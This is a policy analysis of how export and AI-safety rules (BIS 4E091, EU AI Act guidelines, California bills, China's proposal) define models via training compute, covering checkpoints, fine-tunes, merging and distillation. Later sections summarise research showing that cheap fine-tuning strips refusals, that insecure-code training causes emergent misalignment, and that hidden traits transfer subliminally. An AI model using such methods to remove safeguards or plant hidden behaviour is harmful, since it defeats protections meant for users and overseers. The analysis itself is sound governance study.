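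Compressing a model after training does not change its training compute. Copy (c) still took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to produce, even though each weight now has fewer digits. BIS's note on foreign-made weights expressly kept them in the American entry after quantization. An exporter of American weights might argue that rounded values are not values "learned during training", and so not parameters under that entry, but it would be odd to treat American weights differently from foreign-made ones.

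The table applies both measures to Model A's relatives, assuming that no published model had raised the American line.

| Relative | American count against 10^26 | Parameters against 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Checkpoint at 60% | 9 × 10^25: under | 2.5 trillion: over |
| (b) Fine-tune | 1.55 × 10^26: over | 2.5 trillion: over |
| (c) 4-bit copy | 1.5 × 10^26: over | 2.5 trillion: over |
| (d) Copy with adapter | Just above 1.5 × 10^26: over | Just above 2.5 trillion: over |
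| (e) Student | About 1.64 × 10^26, including A's share: over | 70 billion: under |
| (f) Two products | 1.5 × 10^26 each: over | 2.5 trillion each: over |

The measures fail on different models related to A. The checkpoint already has as many parameters as A, so the parameter test covers it even though its training is incomplete. The student's own training used less than a twentieth of the American compute threshold, so it exceeds the threshold only because of the note on synthetic data. China's approach of restricting any model that meets at least one test reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model, but it also restricts more harmless ones.

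### Better methods, longer answers and more models

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with each operation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, with the research group Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. BIS published its entry in January 2025 and withdrew it in November 2026. If the eight-month pace had continued over that period, a developer at the end of it could have matched a January 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.5 × 10^25. The five-to-fourteen-month range gives between about 5 × 10^24 and 3.4 × 10^25.

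That extrapolation may not hold as well for smaller developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual improvements in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the overall efficiency gain. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, efficiency has improved much faster at the frontier than for small models. A threshold well below the frontier would still become outdated, but more slowly than the eight-month figure suggests.

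Counts of training operations also leave out the compute used when someone runs the model. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length before answering. At two operations per active parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer from Model A takes 10^15 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of working takes 10^17. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit on mathematics problems in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. On questions where a small model already had some success, extra compute when answering let it beat a model fourteen times larger. On the hardest questions, more training was the better use of compute.

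The same exported weights can be more or less dangerous depending on the recipient's hardware. A buyer with a large data centre can run many more copies of the model, and run it for longer on each problem, than a buyer with a few machines. A licensing officer could find this difference by asking about the buyer's chips, but not by looking at the model's total training compute, which is the same for both buyers.

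Spending on training has grown so quickly that a fixed compute threshold soon covers many more models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, and developers had announced about two a month during 2024. At that rate, there would be roughly 115 by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected the rate to rise and forecast between 103 and 306 models by then, with 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Since the leading closed developers mostly keep their training compute secret, any current count relies heavily on outside estimates.

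Better methods can let dangerous models fall below the line, which is a reason to lower it, but larger budgets push ordinary models above it, which is a reason to raise it. Kumar and Manning found that a relative line, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the number of licence applications manageable. But it would also stop controlling last year's dangerous models as soon as someone trained a much bigger one, whether or not the public could get anything equivalent. BIS's second note avoided this problem by tying the line to published models.

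### A first filter or a whole definition

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute tracks capability and risk better than the alternatives regulators can measure, that developers can estimate it before training, and that outsiders can verify it to some extent. They don't claim that it measures danger, and they think a threshold should be a first filter that selects models for notification and testing. The test results should then determine what restrictions make sense.

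Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable for thresholds to work as governments have used them. For example, she compares Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 2024, which outperformed it. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training the smaller model took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

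The two positions are closer than they look. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and that regulators will have to update their thresholds, and Hooker's examples mostly show what happens when regulators don't. Pistillo and Villalobos later defended thresholds but acknowledged loopholes, including the reuse of existing models, and proposed closing them. The remaining disagreement is about models that need little compute to be dangerous. A model trained on genetic sequences with well under 10^26 operations might help someone design a pathogen, and the 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on such data. BIS's entry had no equivalent, and no plausible adjustment to a general-purpose threshold would serve the same purpose.

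Neither export rule used compute quite as Heim and Koessler recommend. Under 4E091, a model above the compute threshold faced a presumption of refusal in most of the world, so the threshold settled much of what they wanted to leave to testing. An applicant could try to overcome the presumption, but BIS's stated concern was whether the recipient could keep the weights secure, and evidence that the model was harmless might not have helped. China's proposal leaves officials more room to examine what a restricted model does, because a company can apply for a licence without a published presumption against it, and officials could use the application for that examination. According to 玉渊谭天, companies consulted on the draft now mainly want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

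## Checkpoints and fine-tunes: how much further training makes a new model

A threshold such as 10^26 operations applies to a running total of training compute, which rises throughout the first training run and again whenever someone trains the model further. A rule based on that threshold needs a starting point, so that the developer knows which checkpoints it covers, and a way to decide whether a later fine-tune is the old model or a new one.

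### Three possible starting points

Control could begin when training starts, when total training compute crosses the threshold, or when the developer releases the model. Under 4E091, the American entry for model weights, it began when the compute crossed the threshold. BIS mentioned checkpoints only in the note on synthetic data.

Suppose Model A's developer trains at a steady rate for 100 days. It saves checkpoint (a) on day 60, at 9 × 10^25 operations, and reaches 10^26 about a week later, after another 3.3 trillion tokens. The entry's licence requirement applied to the weights from day 67 but not to those from day 60.

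The gap in ability between (a) and even the finished model may be modest. The DeepMind researchers who trained Chinchilla fitted a formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Going from 30 trillion tokens to 50 trillion lowers the predicted loss by about 0.009, or roughly half a percent. This estimate is rough because the researchers fitted the formula to dense models much smaller than A. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle is probably somewhat worse than the formula suggests. A small difference in loss can matter a good deal on hard problems, but whoever receives (a) still has most of Model A.

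A recipient with enough chips could also finish training the model. The entry covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American controls, so the recipient would have needed a licence to send the completed model to another country or transfer it to someone else in the same country, but not to keep it.

BIS came closer to closing this gap in its conditions for data centres. A company that wanted general approval to receive large numbers of advanced chips had to agree not to train a 4E091 model, "in whole or in part", outside the United States and 18 favoured countries. The text is in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Running the last 40% of Model A's training would have counted as training such a model in part. But the condition bound only companies that applied for this approval.

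Applying the control only at release would be simpler for exporters but too late for its main purposes. A thief would want an unreleased model at least as much as one already on sale. Foreign engineers may work with the weights for months before launch, and a company can use a model internally without ever selling it.

Starting at the beginning of training avoids those problems, because developers plan their compute in advance. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 takes this approach to developers, though not to models. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but doesn't restrict transfers. A company counts as a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The model becomes a "frontier model" only when its training has passed that figure. Model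 A's developer would therefore come under the law from the first day of training, but checkpoint (a), at 9 × 10^25 operations, is not a frontier model.

Intent has drawbacks as a test for exports. A checkpoint from the first hour of A's training produces gibberish, so its export doesn't need to be controlled. If a run planned for 1.5 × 10^26 operations fails at 2 × 10^24, the resulting model is weak, even though its developer intended to make a strong one. A developer could also plan for 9.5 × 10^25 operations, export the resulting model, and then decide to continue training it.

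China's proposed parameter test would also cover early checkpoints, but for a different reason. Developers normally fix a model's parameter count before training, so A has 2.5 trillion parameters from the first step, which puts it over the 2-trillion line. China could avoid this by controlling only "key" checkpoints, but the ministries would have to explain which of the many checkpoints saved during a long run count. One workable definition would be any checkpoint the developer used as the starting point for post-training, since the developer's records would identify it. However, a checkpoint saved just before that one could be nearly as good and would not be controlled.

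### The European Union's single lifecycle

The most detailed official answer to when one model becomes another comes from the European Union's AI Act. The Act governs companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, so it focuses on who must document and test a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

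The Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where a model begins and ends, so it reads "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run, after any small experimental runs. Everything the developer does to the model from then on, before or after launch, belongs to the same lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, stresses that later work by the original developer never produces a new model, however much compute it takes.

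Model A and checkpoint (a) are therefore one model in the EU. The fine-tune (b), the 4-bit copy (c) and the adapter copy (d) are also part of that model if A's developer made them. The same reading would make Anthropic's Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a single model if they came from one pretraining run, although the American order of June 2026 named only Fable 5.

This also affects when a developer must notify the Commission. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so deserves closer supervision, once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before pretraining starts, since companies allocate compute in advance. A's developer would expect 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so it would have to notify the Commission before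 training started or very soon afterwards. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the compute it actually uses, which covers companies that plan a small run and then extend it.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the guidelines, developers should still manage risks and protect the weights throughout the model's lifecycle. It is unclear how far these expectations apply to a checkpoint from a training run whose results the developer never sells.

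Treating successive versions as a single lifecycle suits continuing duties, such as keeping documentation current and assessing risks. A company shouldn't be able to escape those duties by calling the March version a new model, but it shouldn't have to start over either. An export licence is different because an official approves one thing at one moment. Suppose BIS licensed Model A for a customer's servers in Brazil in January. By December the developer has added 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, which raises the total by two-thirds, and sends the customer an update. On the European reading the update is still Model A, so the licence would cover it even though no official has examined it. An export rule that used the same lifecycle approach would need to specify which later versions require a new application, as BIS already does for encryption products.

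### When somebody else does the training

The Commission applies a different test to what its guidelines call a downstream modifier, someone who trains the model further but is neither the original developer nor working on its behalf. In principle, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This follows the EU's general product guidance, under which an overhaul meant to change a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product.

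Since few modifiers could measure such a difference, the Commission adds an indicative test based on compute. The modifier becomes a provider if

M > C / 3

where M is the compute used for the modification and C is the compute used to train the original. For Model A the line is 5 × 10^25 operations, enough for about 16.7 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach it and describes the test as looking to the future.

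It chose a fraction because training on a given amount of text takes more operations in a large model than in a small one. If the line were a fixed number of operations, someone could train a small model on far more new text than a large one before crossing it. With the line at a third of the original operations, the modifier of either model crosses it by adding a third as much text as the original developer used. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so its line is 2.4 × 10^23 operations, or 5 trillion tokens.

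The test requires the modifier to know C, which developers of closed models mostly keep secret. If the modifier can't be expected to know C and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

The fallback can reverse the result, even when two firms produce identical files. Fine-tune (b) took 5 × 10^24 operations. A firm that knows A's compute is at a tenth of its threshold and has no new duties. A firm that can't find out A's compute is over the fallback threshold and must take on the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, which include evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and securing the weights. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to ask the original developer for A's compute, and perhaps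 to insist on it in the contract.

Even a known number may be imprecise, because the guidelines accept an estimate accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A's developer could properly report anything from about 1.15 × 10^26 to 2.1 × 10^26, which would put the modifier's threshold anywhere between 3.8 × 10^25 and 7.1 × 10^25.

It isn't always obvious who the modifier is. Many companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, where the customer supplies the examples and the company runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, A's developer would often count as the modifier, rather than the customer. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later set of official answers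 also links responsibility to the degree of modification and to operational control. It adds that officials have so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies, so there is little enforcement practice to show how they would decide a close case.

### The American allowance for published models

BIS's exemption for published weights in entry 4E091 also covered models derived from them. Without a limit on further training, a company could have taken a small published model, trained it with 10^27 operations and exported the result freely.

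The entry therefore withdrew the exemption if the additional training exceeded

max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × R)

where R is the number of operations needed to match the best published model. The second figure is the larger one once R passes 10^26. The introduction to the same document gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. The regulation itself has 2.5 × 10^25, and that would normally prevail, but an exporter who had added 2.2 × 10^25 operations would have been wise to ask.

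A model that went over the allowance was controlled only if its total training also reached 10^26 operations and at least R. Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10^25 operations and nobody could have matched it with fewer. If a company had privately trained that model for another 2 × 10^25 operations, the result would have been over the main threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26, but exempt because of the allowance. If the company had added 3 × 10^25 instead, it would have needed a licence.

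BIS based the percentage on the best published model, not the one the company had started from. A company that began with a small model trained with 10^23 operations could therefore add 2.5 × 10^25, or 250 times the original training, and still claim the exemption. This hardly mattered in practice, because the model's total would still have been far below 10^26. The allowance made a difference only for published models already close to the frontier.

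The American wording dealt with chains of modifications better than the European test does. It counted all the additional training that separated a private model from the published weights, so three companies that each added 10^25 operations in turn, without publishing, would together have exceeded the allowance. The European test compares each modifier's own work with the original model. If three firms in turn each added 4 × 10^25 operations to Model A, they would nearly double its training, but on the most natural reading none of them would become a provider. The American count would have restarted from zero if one of the companies had published its version, though that company would also have given its work away.

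BIS's conditions for data centres contained a similar figure. An approved company could fine-tune an already controlled model, even outside the favoured countries, using up to 25% as many operations as the model's original training. For Model A, that limit is 3.75 × 10^25 operations.

### California's two approaches

Apart from its cost conditions, California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning a covered model used less than that, the copy was a "derivative" and the original developer remained responsible for it. Otherwise, the copy became a covered model in its own right, and whoever fine-tuned it took on a developer's duties. For Model A, that threshold is 20% of the original training compute.

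Senate Bill 53, which replaced it the following year, has no separate threshold for fine-tunes. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by dividing its work into a base model and a series of upgrades. The law is less clear about developers who modify another company's model. Fine-tune (b) has 1.55 × 10^26 operations behind it, so it looks like a frontier model no matter who made it. But someone who added only 5 × 10^24 operations to another company's model probably isn't a frontier developer, because they neither used nor intended to use enough compute.

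The table shows how far an outsider could train Model A under each rule before its legal position changed. For 4E091, it assumes that A's developer had published the weights and that matching A would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Line for further training | Tokens | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, A's compute known | 5 × 10^25 | 16.7 trillion | Modifier takes on a provider's duties |
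| EU guidelines, A's compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 trillion | The same |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | 10 trillion | Modifier becomes developer of a new covered model |
| 4E091 (rescinded) | 3.75 × 10^25 | 12.5 trillion | New weights need an export licence |
| SB 53 | None | None | All operations count towards 10^26 |

Apart from the fallback, the thresholds are within a factor of two of each other, and all of them are far above the amount of training in ordinary fine-tuning. The drafters don't seem to have derived them from evidence about when a model's behaviour changes. The Commission says it *expects* a significant change at one third, and BIS explained only that users of open models need room for a relatively small amount of further training.

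### The fine-tune, the 4-bit copy and the adapter

With Model A closed, as it is in the original example, the rules give the following results.

| Relative | 4E091 | EU guidelines | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Fine-tune, 5 × 10^24 added | Controlled, at 1.55 × 10^26 | Same model if A's developer made it; otherwise depends on whether the modifier knows A's compute | Derivative of A | Frontier model |
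| (c) 4-bit copy | Controlled | No new provider | Derivative of A | Probably a frontier model |
| (d) Copy with adapter | Controlled | No new provider | Derivative of A | Frontier model |

No rule exempts a closed model from control because of a small modification. Under 4E091, the operations used in further training only raised the model's training total. BIS's note on foreign-made weights also kept a model under US jurisdiction if a company abroad trained it on controlled chips and then fine-tuned it on uncontrolled ones.

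The rules differ much more if A's developer publishes the weights. 4E091 would have exempted (b), (c) and (d), because the largest of them adds 5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the allowance of 3.75 × 10^25. The European duties would still apply, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk. SB 1047 would still have held the original developer responsible for copies that other people had altered, which was one of the main complaints about the bill.

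Any test based on further training misses changes that involve none, such as the 4-bit copy. Simple quantization requires no training, so the modifier's compute is close to zero and can never reach a one-third threshold. This doesn't matter when the copy behaves like the original. But deleting a quarter of A's expert blocks, or changing the instructions that go with the model, also involves no training and may affect its behaviour more. SB 1047's list of derivatives included copies altered without fine-tuning.

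The adapter raises a different problem because its owner can send it without the rest of the model. Suppose someone trains an adapter with ten million weights on 100 million tokens. The original weights stay frozen, so the training program doesn't calculate updates for them, but it still must run every token through A and pass the errors back. That takes about four operations per active parameter per token, or 2 × 10^20 in all. If this is the relevant figure, the adapter alone is far below any threshold.

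But 4E091 controlled every learned value in a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the adapter's ten million numbers are learned values in such a model. On that reading, an engineer would have needed a licence to email a 20-megabyte file. Requiring one makes some sense only if the recipient already has model A, because the file is useless without it. SB 1047 would have covered the combined model but not the separate file, because the file alone isn't a copy of a model.

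### Averaging two fine-tunes

Merging makes the gap between the operations needed to create a model and the total operations behind it even larger. Suppose two teams fine-tune Model A, one for chemistry and one for programming, and each uses 5 × 10^24 operations. Averaging the two sets of weights, each with 2.5 trillion parameters, then takes on the order of 10^13 operations, fewer than Model A performs to read a hundred tokens. The merged model may have much of both specialities, though merging sometimes damages one or both.

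The total for the merged model depends on whether its maker counts A's original training once or twice:

- once: 1.5 × 10^26 + 5 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^24 = 1.6 × 10^26
- twice: 1.55 × 10^26 + 1.55 × 10^26 = 3.1 × 10^26

The rule against double counting in BIS's note on synthetic data would work equally well for merged models. The Commission tells developers to include the compute used to train all the weights they combine, but doesn't mention double counting. Counting shared training once is surely the better reading, since it happened only once.

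The European answer is less clear for a downstream modifier. Suppose a firm that had trained neither version merged the chemistry version into the programming version. The compute used for the modification could be that of the averaging itself, which is effectively zero, the 5 × 10^24 operations of chemistry training, or everything behind the chemistry version, 1.55 × 10^26 operations, which is far more than a third of the original. The firm would become a provider on the last reading but not on the first, and probably not on the second if it knew A's compute.

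Merging can also take a model over a threshold. Two teams each start from checkpoint (a), at 9 × 10^25 operations, and add 5 × 10^24. Each resulting model, at 9.5 × 10^25, would have been outside 4E091. Averaging their weights produces a model with exactly 10^26 operations behind it, which would have been inside. An exporter could have sent both files abroad without a licence and left the recipient to combine them. BIS could have treated this as a single export in two parts, as it might with a machine shipped in pieces, but the entry had no rule to that effect.

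### Whether little compute means little change

All the allowances for further training rest on the assumption that a small amount of it changes a model only a little. Experiments show that this assumption is often false.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 1,000 problems with worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on the 2024 edition of a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 8 out of 30 to 15, and to 17 when the researchers also made it work longer on each problem. Thirty questions is a small test, but the model also improved on a larger set of mathematics problems and on a science test.

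The run took fewer than 2.5 × 10^19 operations, even assuming the processors ran at peak speed throughout. The original training, on 18 trillion tokens, took about 3.5 × 10^24. The additional training therefore used less than 1/100,000 of the original compute, and the researchers could have repeated it more than 40,000 times before reaching the European threshold.

Even less training can change a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The model complied with under 2% of 330 harmful requests before this training and almost 90% afterward. Training on harmless data also weakened its refusals, though by much less. If ten examples repeated a few times come to 15,000 tokens,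 the same amount of training on Model A would take 4.5 × 10^16 operations, about one three-billionth of its total training compute.

Further training can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Training on secure code had no such effect, so the cause was the content of the examples, not their number.

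The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and companies that offer fine-tuning now screen what customers submit, though someone who holds the weights faces no such screening. The experiments also mostly brought out or redirected abilities that the models already had. A thousand examples probably can't teach a model a whole science that was missing from its pretraining. That distinction may not matter much to an export official, because a recipient can misuse an ability whether fine-tuning added it or brought it out.

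The assumption also fails in the other direction. The loss formula above predicts that training Model A on another 16.7 trillion tokens of similar text would lower its loss by about a quarter of one percent. A firm that did this would cross the European threshold and become the provider of a model barely distinguishable from the original. *s1* nearly doubled a score with training that falls far short of that threshold.

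artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* makes the same criticism of the one-third test. It accepts that the test may be useful for fine-tuning but warns that other modifications can change a model's behaviour and risks substantially without much computation.

An alternative is to measure how much the model itself has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, describes two ways to do this: comparing the two models' capability profiles, or comparing their answers question by question. It presents these direct measurements alongside proxies such as the compute and data used for the modification. According to the European Commission (2025), the series to which the study belongs informed the guidelines, so this alternative was available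 to officials when they chose compute. A proxy is much cheaper for the many small firms that fine-tune models, and a direct comparison detects only the changes that evaluators test for.

### Allocating responsibility and controlling transfers

Defenders of the one-third rule can reply that it is meant to determine who must do the paperwork and manage the risks, not to measure danger. If a small firm fine-tunes Model A on its customer emails, A's developer is still responsible for A, and making the firm repeat the developer's safety evaluations would achieve very little. The Commission says it wants the great majority of developers to build on existing models without excessive burden. For most models, even a modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only the modification.

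The guidelines fit this reply fairly well. The Commission justifies transferring the systemic-risk duties by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. By implication, the provider should foresee smaller modifications, including the kind that removes safeguards for a few cents. SB 1047 made the same division explicit. Under this division, the original developer is still responsible for a small, dangerous fine-tune, although it can do very little about one after publishing the model's weights.

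The reply doesn't work for a rule on transfers, because an export official needs to know whether a particular file may leave, and once it has left, there may be nobody within reach to hold responsible. Further training should never release a closed model from control, and under 4E091 it didn't. The allowance matters only for private models built on published weights, and there BIS had a better argument than the claim that little compute means little change. If a company can use little compute to make a dangerous modification to weights that anyone can download, a foreign government can too, so stopping the company's export would delay that government by days or weeks.

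On this view, the allowance measures how hard the modification would be to repeat. Compute is a reasonable guide to that when the training data is easy to get, as it was in the experiments above, but a poor one when the data is scarce. Suppose a drug company trains a published model on thirty years of unpublished toxicity experiments, using 10^22 operations. That is a 2,500th of the smallest allowance 4E091 offered, so the company could have sent the weights almost anywhere without a licence under that entry. Yet without the company's data, a foreign laboratory with the same published model and a thousand times the computing power could not have produced those weights.

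## Distilled models: descent without shared weights

A fine-tune contains the weights of the model it came from, in altered form, so a rule on weights can usually cover it. A distilled model may contain none of its teacher's weights, because its developer needs only the teacher's answers to train it. Officials who want to control such a model have to decide how much its origin matters when it shares no weights with its teacher.

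### Learning from probabilities and from text

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and the program running it then picks one. In the older kind of distillation, the student learns from the whole list. At each position in a text, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two lists match. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 93% and Sydney 4%. The student then learns the answer and also which mistake is most plausible, so it gets more from each token than it would from ordinary text.

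This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and in its simplest form the two models must share a vocabulary. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Outsiders therefore mostly collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them. In the formula, p(v) becomes 1 for the token the teacher chose and 0 for all the others. The student learns less from each answer this way, but it can still learn a lot from answers that include step-by-step working.

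Neither method copies any weights. The training program corrects the student's weights using the student's own errors, so the student can differ from the teacher in size and design. It can start from random weights or from a model that another company has published. In the *s1* experiment, a Google model wrote the 1,000 worked solutions used to train an Alibaba model, but the student's weights can be traced only to Alibaba.

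### What a student keeps

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early public demonstration of distillation in January 2025, when it released a reasoning model, R1, along with six smaller students. It made the students by fine-tuning published Qwen and Llama models, from Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

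| Model | Mathematics exam (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion parameters | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion (Qwen) | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion (Qwen) | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion (Qwen) | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 with a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student scored about a quarter as high as R1 on programming, and its science score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

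DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples. That version scored 47.0 on the mathematics exam, compared with 72.6 for the student, so much of the student's improvement came from R1. Distillation also took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the training took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, less than 1/2,000 of what Alibaba had used to train the original model.

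These tests have short answers that a program can check, and a student that does well on them may know much less than its teacher about other things. A stronger teacher also doesn't always produce a better student. Li, Yue and colleagues found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short solutions or from weaker teachers than from the long reasoning of strong ones.

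### Traits that the text doesn't mention

A student can also pick up traits that do not appear in its training text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported this effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) repeated the procedure on open models. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it may now say "cat" much more often. In one of the original experiments, a small OpenAI model's preference for owls rose from 12% to about 60%.

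Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's starting weights plus a small change, Δ. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, measured by squared error, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two changes is

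Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers and the change concerned cats. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

The proof does not establish how large the effect will be, and Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained adapters of different sizes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally named wolves 8.9% of the time. A medium-sized adapter raised this to 50.4%, but the largest adapter in the comparison raised it only to 10.3%. Without the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training examples, the medium-sized adapter's figure fell to 12.9%. The effect vanished when they retrained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

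For lineage, this suggests that a student's starting weights matter as well as its training text. If the developer of model A's student (e) trained it from random weights, the student should have learned from A only what the text conveys, so an official could judge a good deal by reading samples. If the developer had started from one of A's own checkpoints, harmless-looking text might also have passed on hidden traits. The experiments concerned preferences and, in some of Cloud and colleagues' tests, a tendency to misbehave, so they are not evidence that a list of numbers can teach a model to break into computers. The absence of a hidden trait would not show that two models are unrelated, because the effect often fails between closely related models.

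### Counting the teacher's work

Training the student (e) took 4.2 × 10^24 operations, and generating its 10 trillion tokens of training text with A took about 10^25 more. The total is about 1.42 × 10^25, so the student exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 only if its developer counts the operations used to generate the text.

The European Commission tells developers to count the operations used to generate the text, including any text they discarded, if the text is not publicly accessible. If A had generated 20 trillion tokens and the developer had kept the better half, the total would be 2.42 × 10^25 operations. Developers don't have to count the operations that trained the teacher. Under the American entry 4E091, they had to count those too if the teacher's weights were unpublished and its text accounted for more than 10% of the student's training.

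| What the developer counts | Total for student (e) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 4.2 × 10^24 | Under both thresholds |
| EU method, text not public | 1.42 × 10^25 | Over the EU's 10^25 |
| EU method, text public | 4.2 × 10^24 | Under the EU's 10^25 |
| 4E091, text not published | About 1.64 × 10^26 | Over the American 10^26 |
| 4E091, text published | 4.2 × 10^24 | Under the American 10^26 |

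Publishing the training text thus lowers the American total by a factor of about 39 without changing the student. The Commission leaves out public text because developers may be unable to tell it from anything else on the web. Few companies would release 10 trillion valuable tokens just to lower a total, because their rivals could train on them too.

A developer that doesn't own the teacher may be unable to do the calculation. With 10 trillion tokens of text, the student crosses the European threshold if the teacher has more than 290 billion active parameters, and companies rarely disclose active parameter counts for closed models. An outsider might struggle to estimate within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows.

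Both methods also miss small, well-chosen sets of answers. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of web text and then on 10 billion tokens from A. A's text makes up less than 0.1% of the training, below the 10% in the American note, so the exporter would count nothing for A. The European method would add 10^22 operations to a total of 6.3 × 10^24, which makes no practical difference. Yet 10 billion tokens is more than twice the size of DeepSeek's set of examples, if they are as long as assumed above.

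A teacher model can improve a student without writing any of its training text. A developer could have A grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, or pick the best pages from a web collection. BIS excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data", which seems to cover picking pages. Its note on generated data does not clearly apply to grades, although a good grader can improve a student a lot.

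### New York's distillation clause

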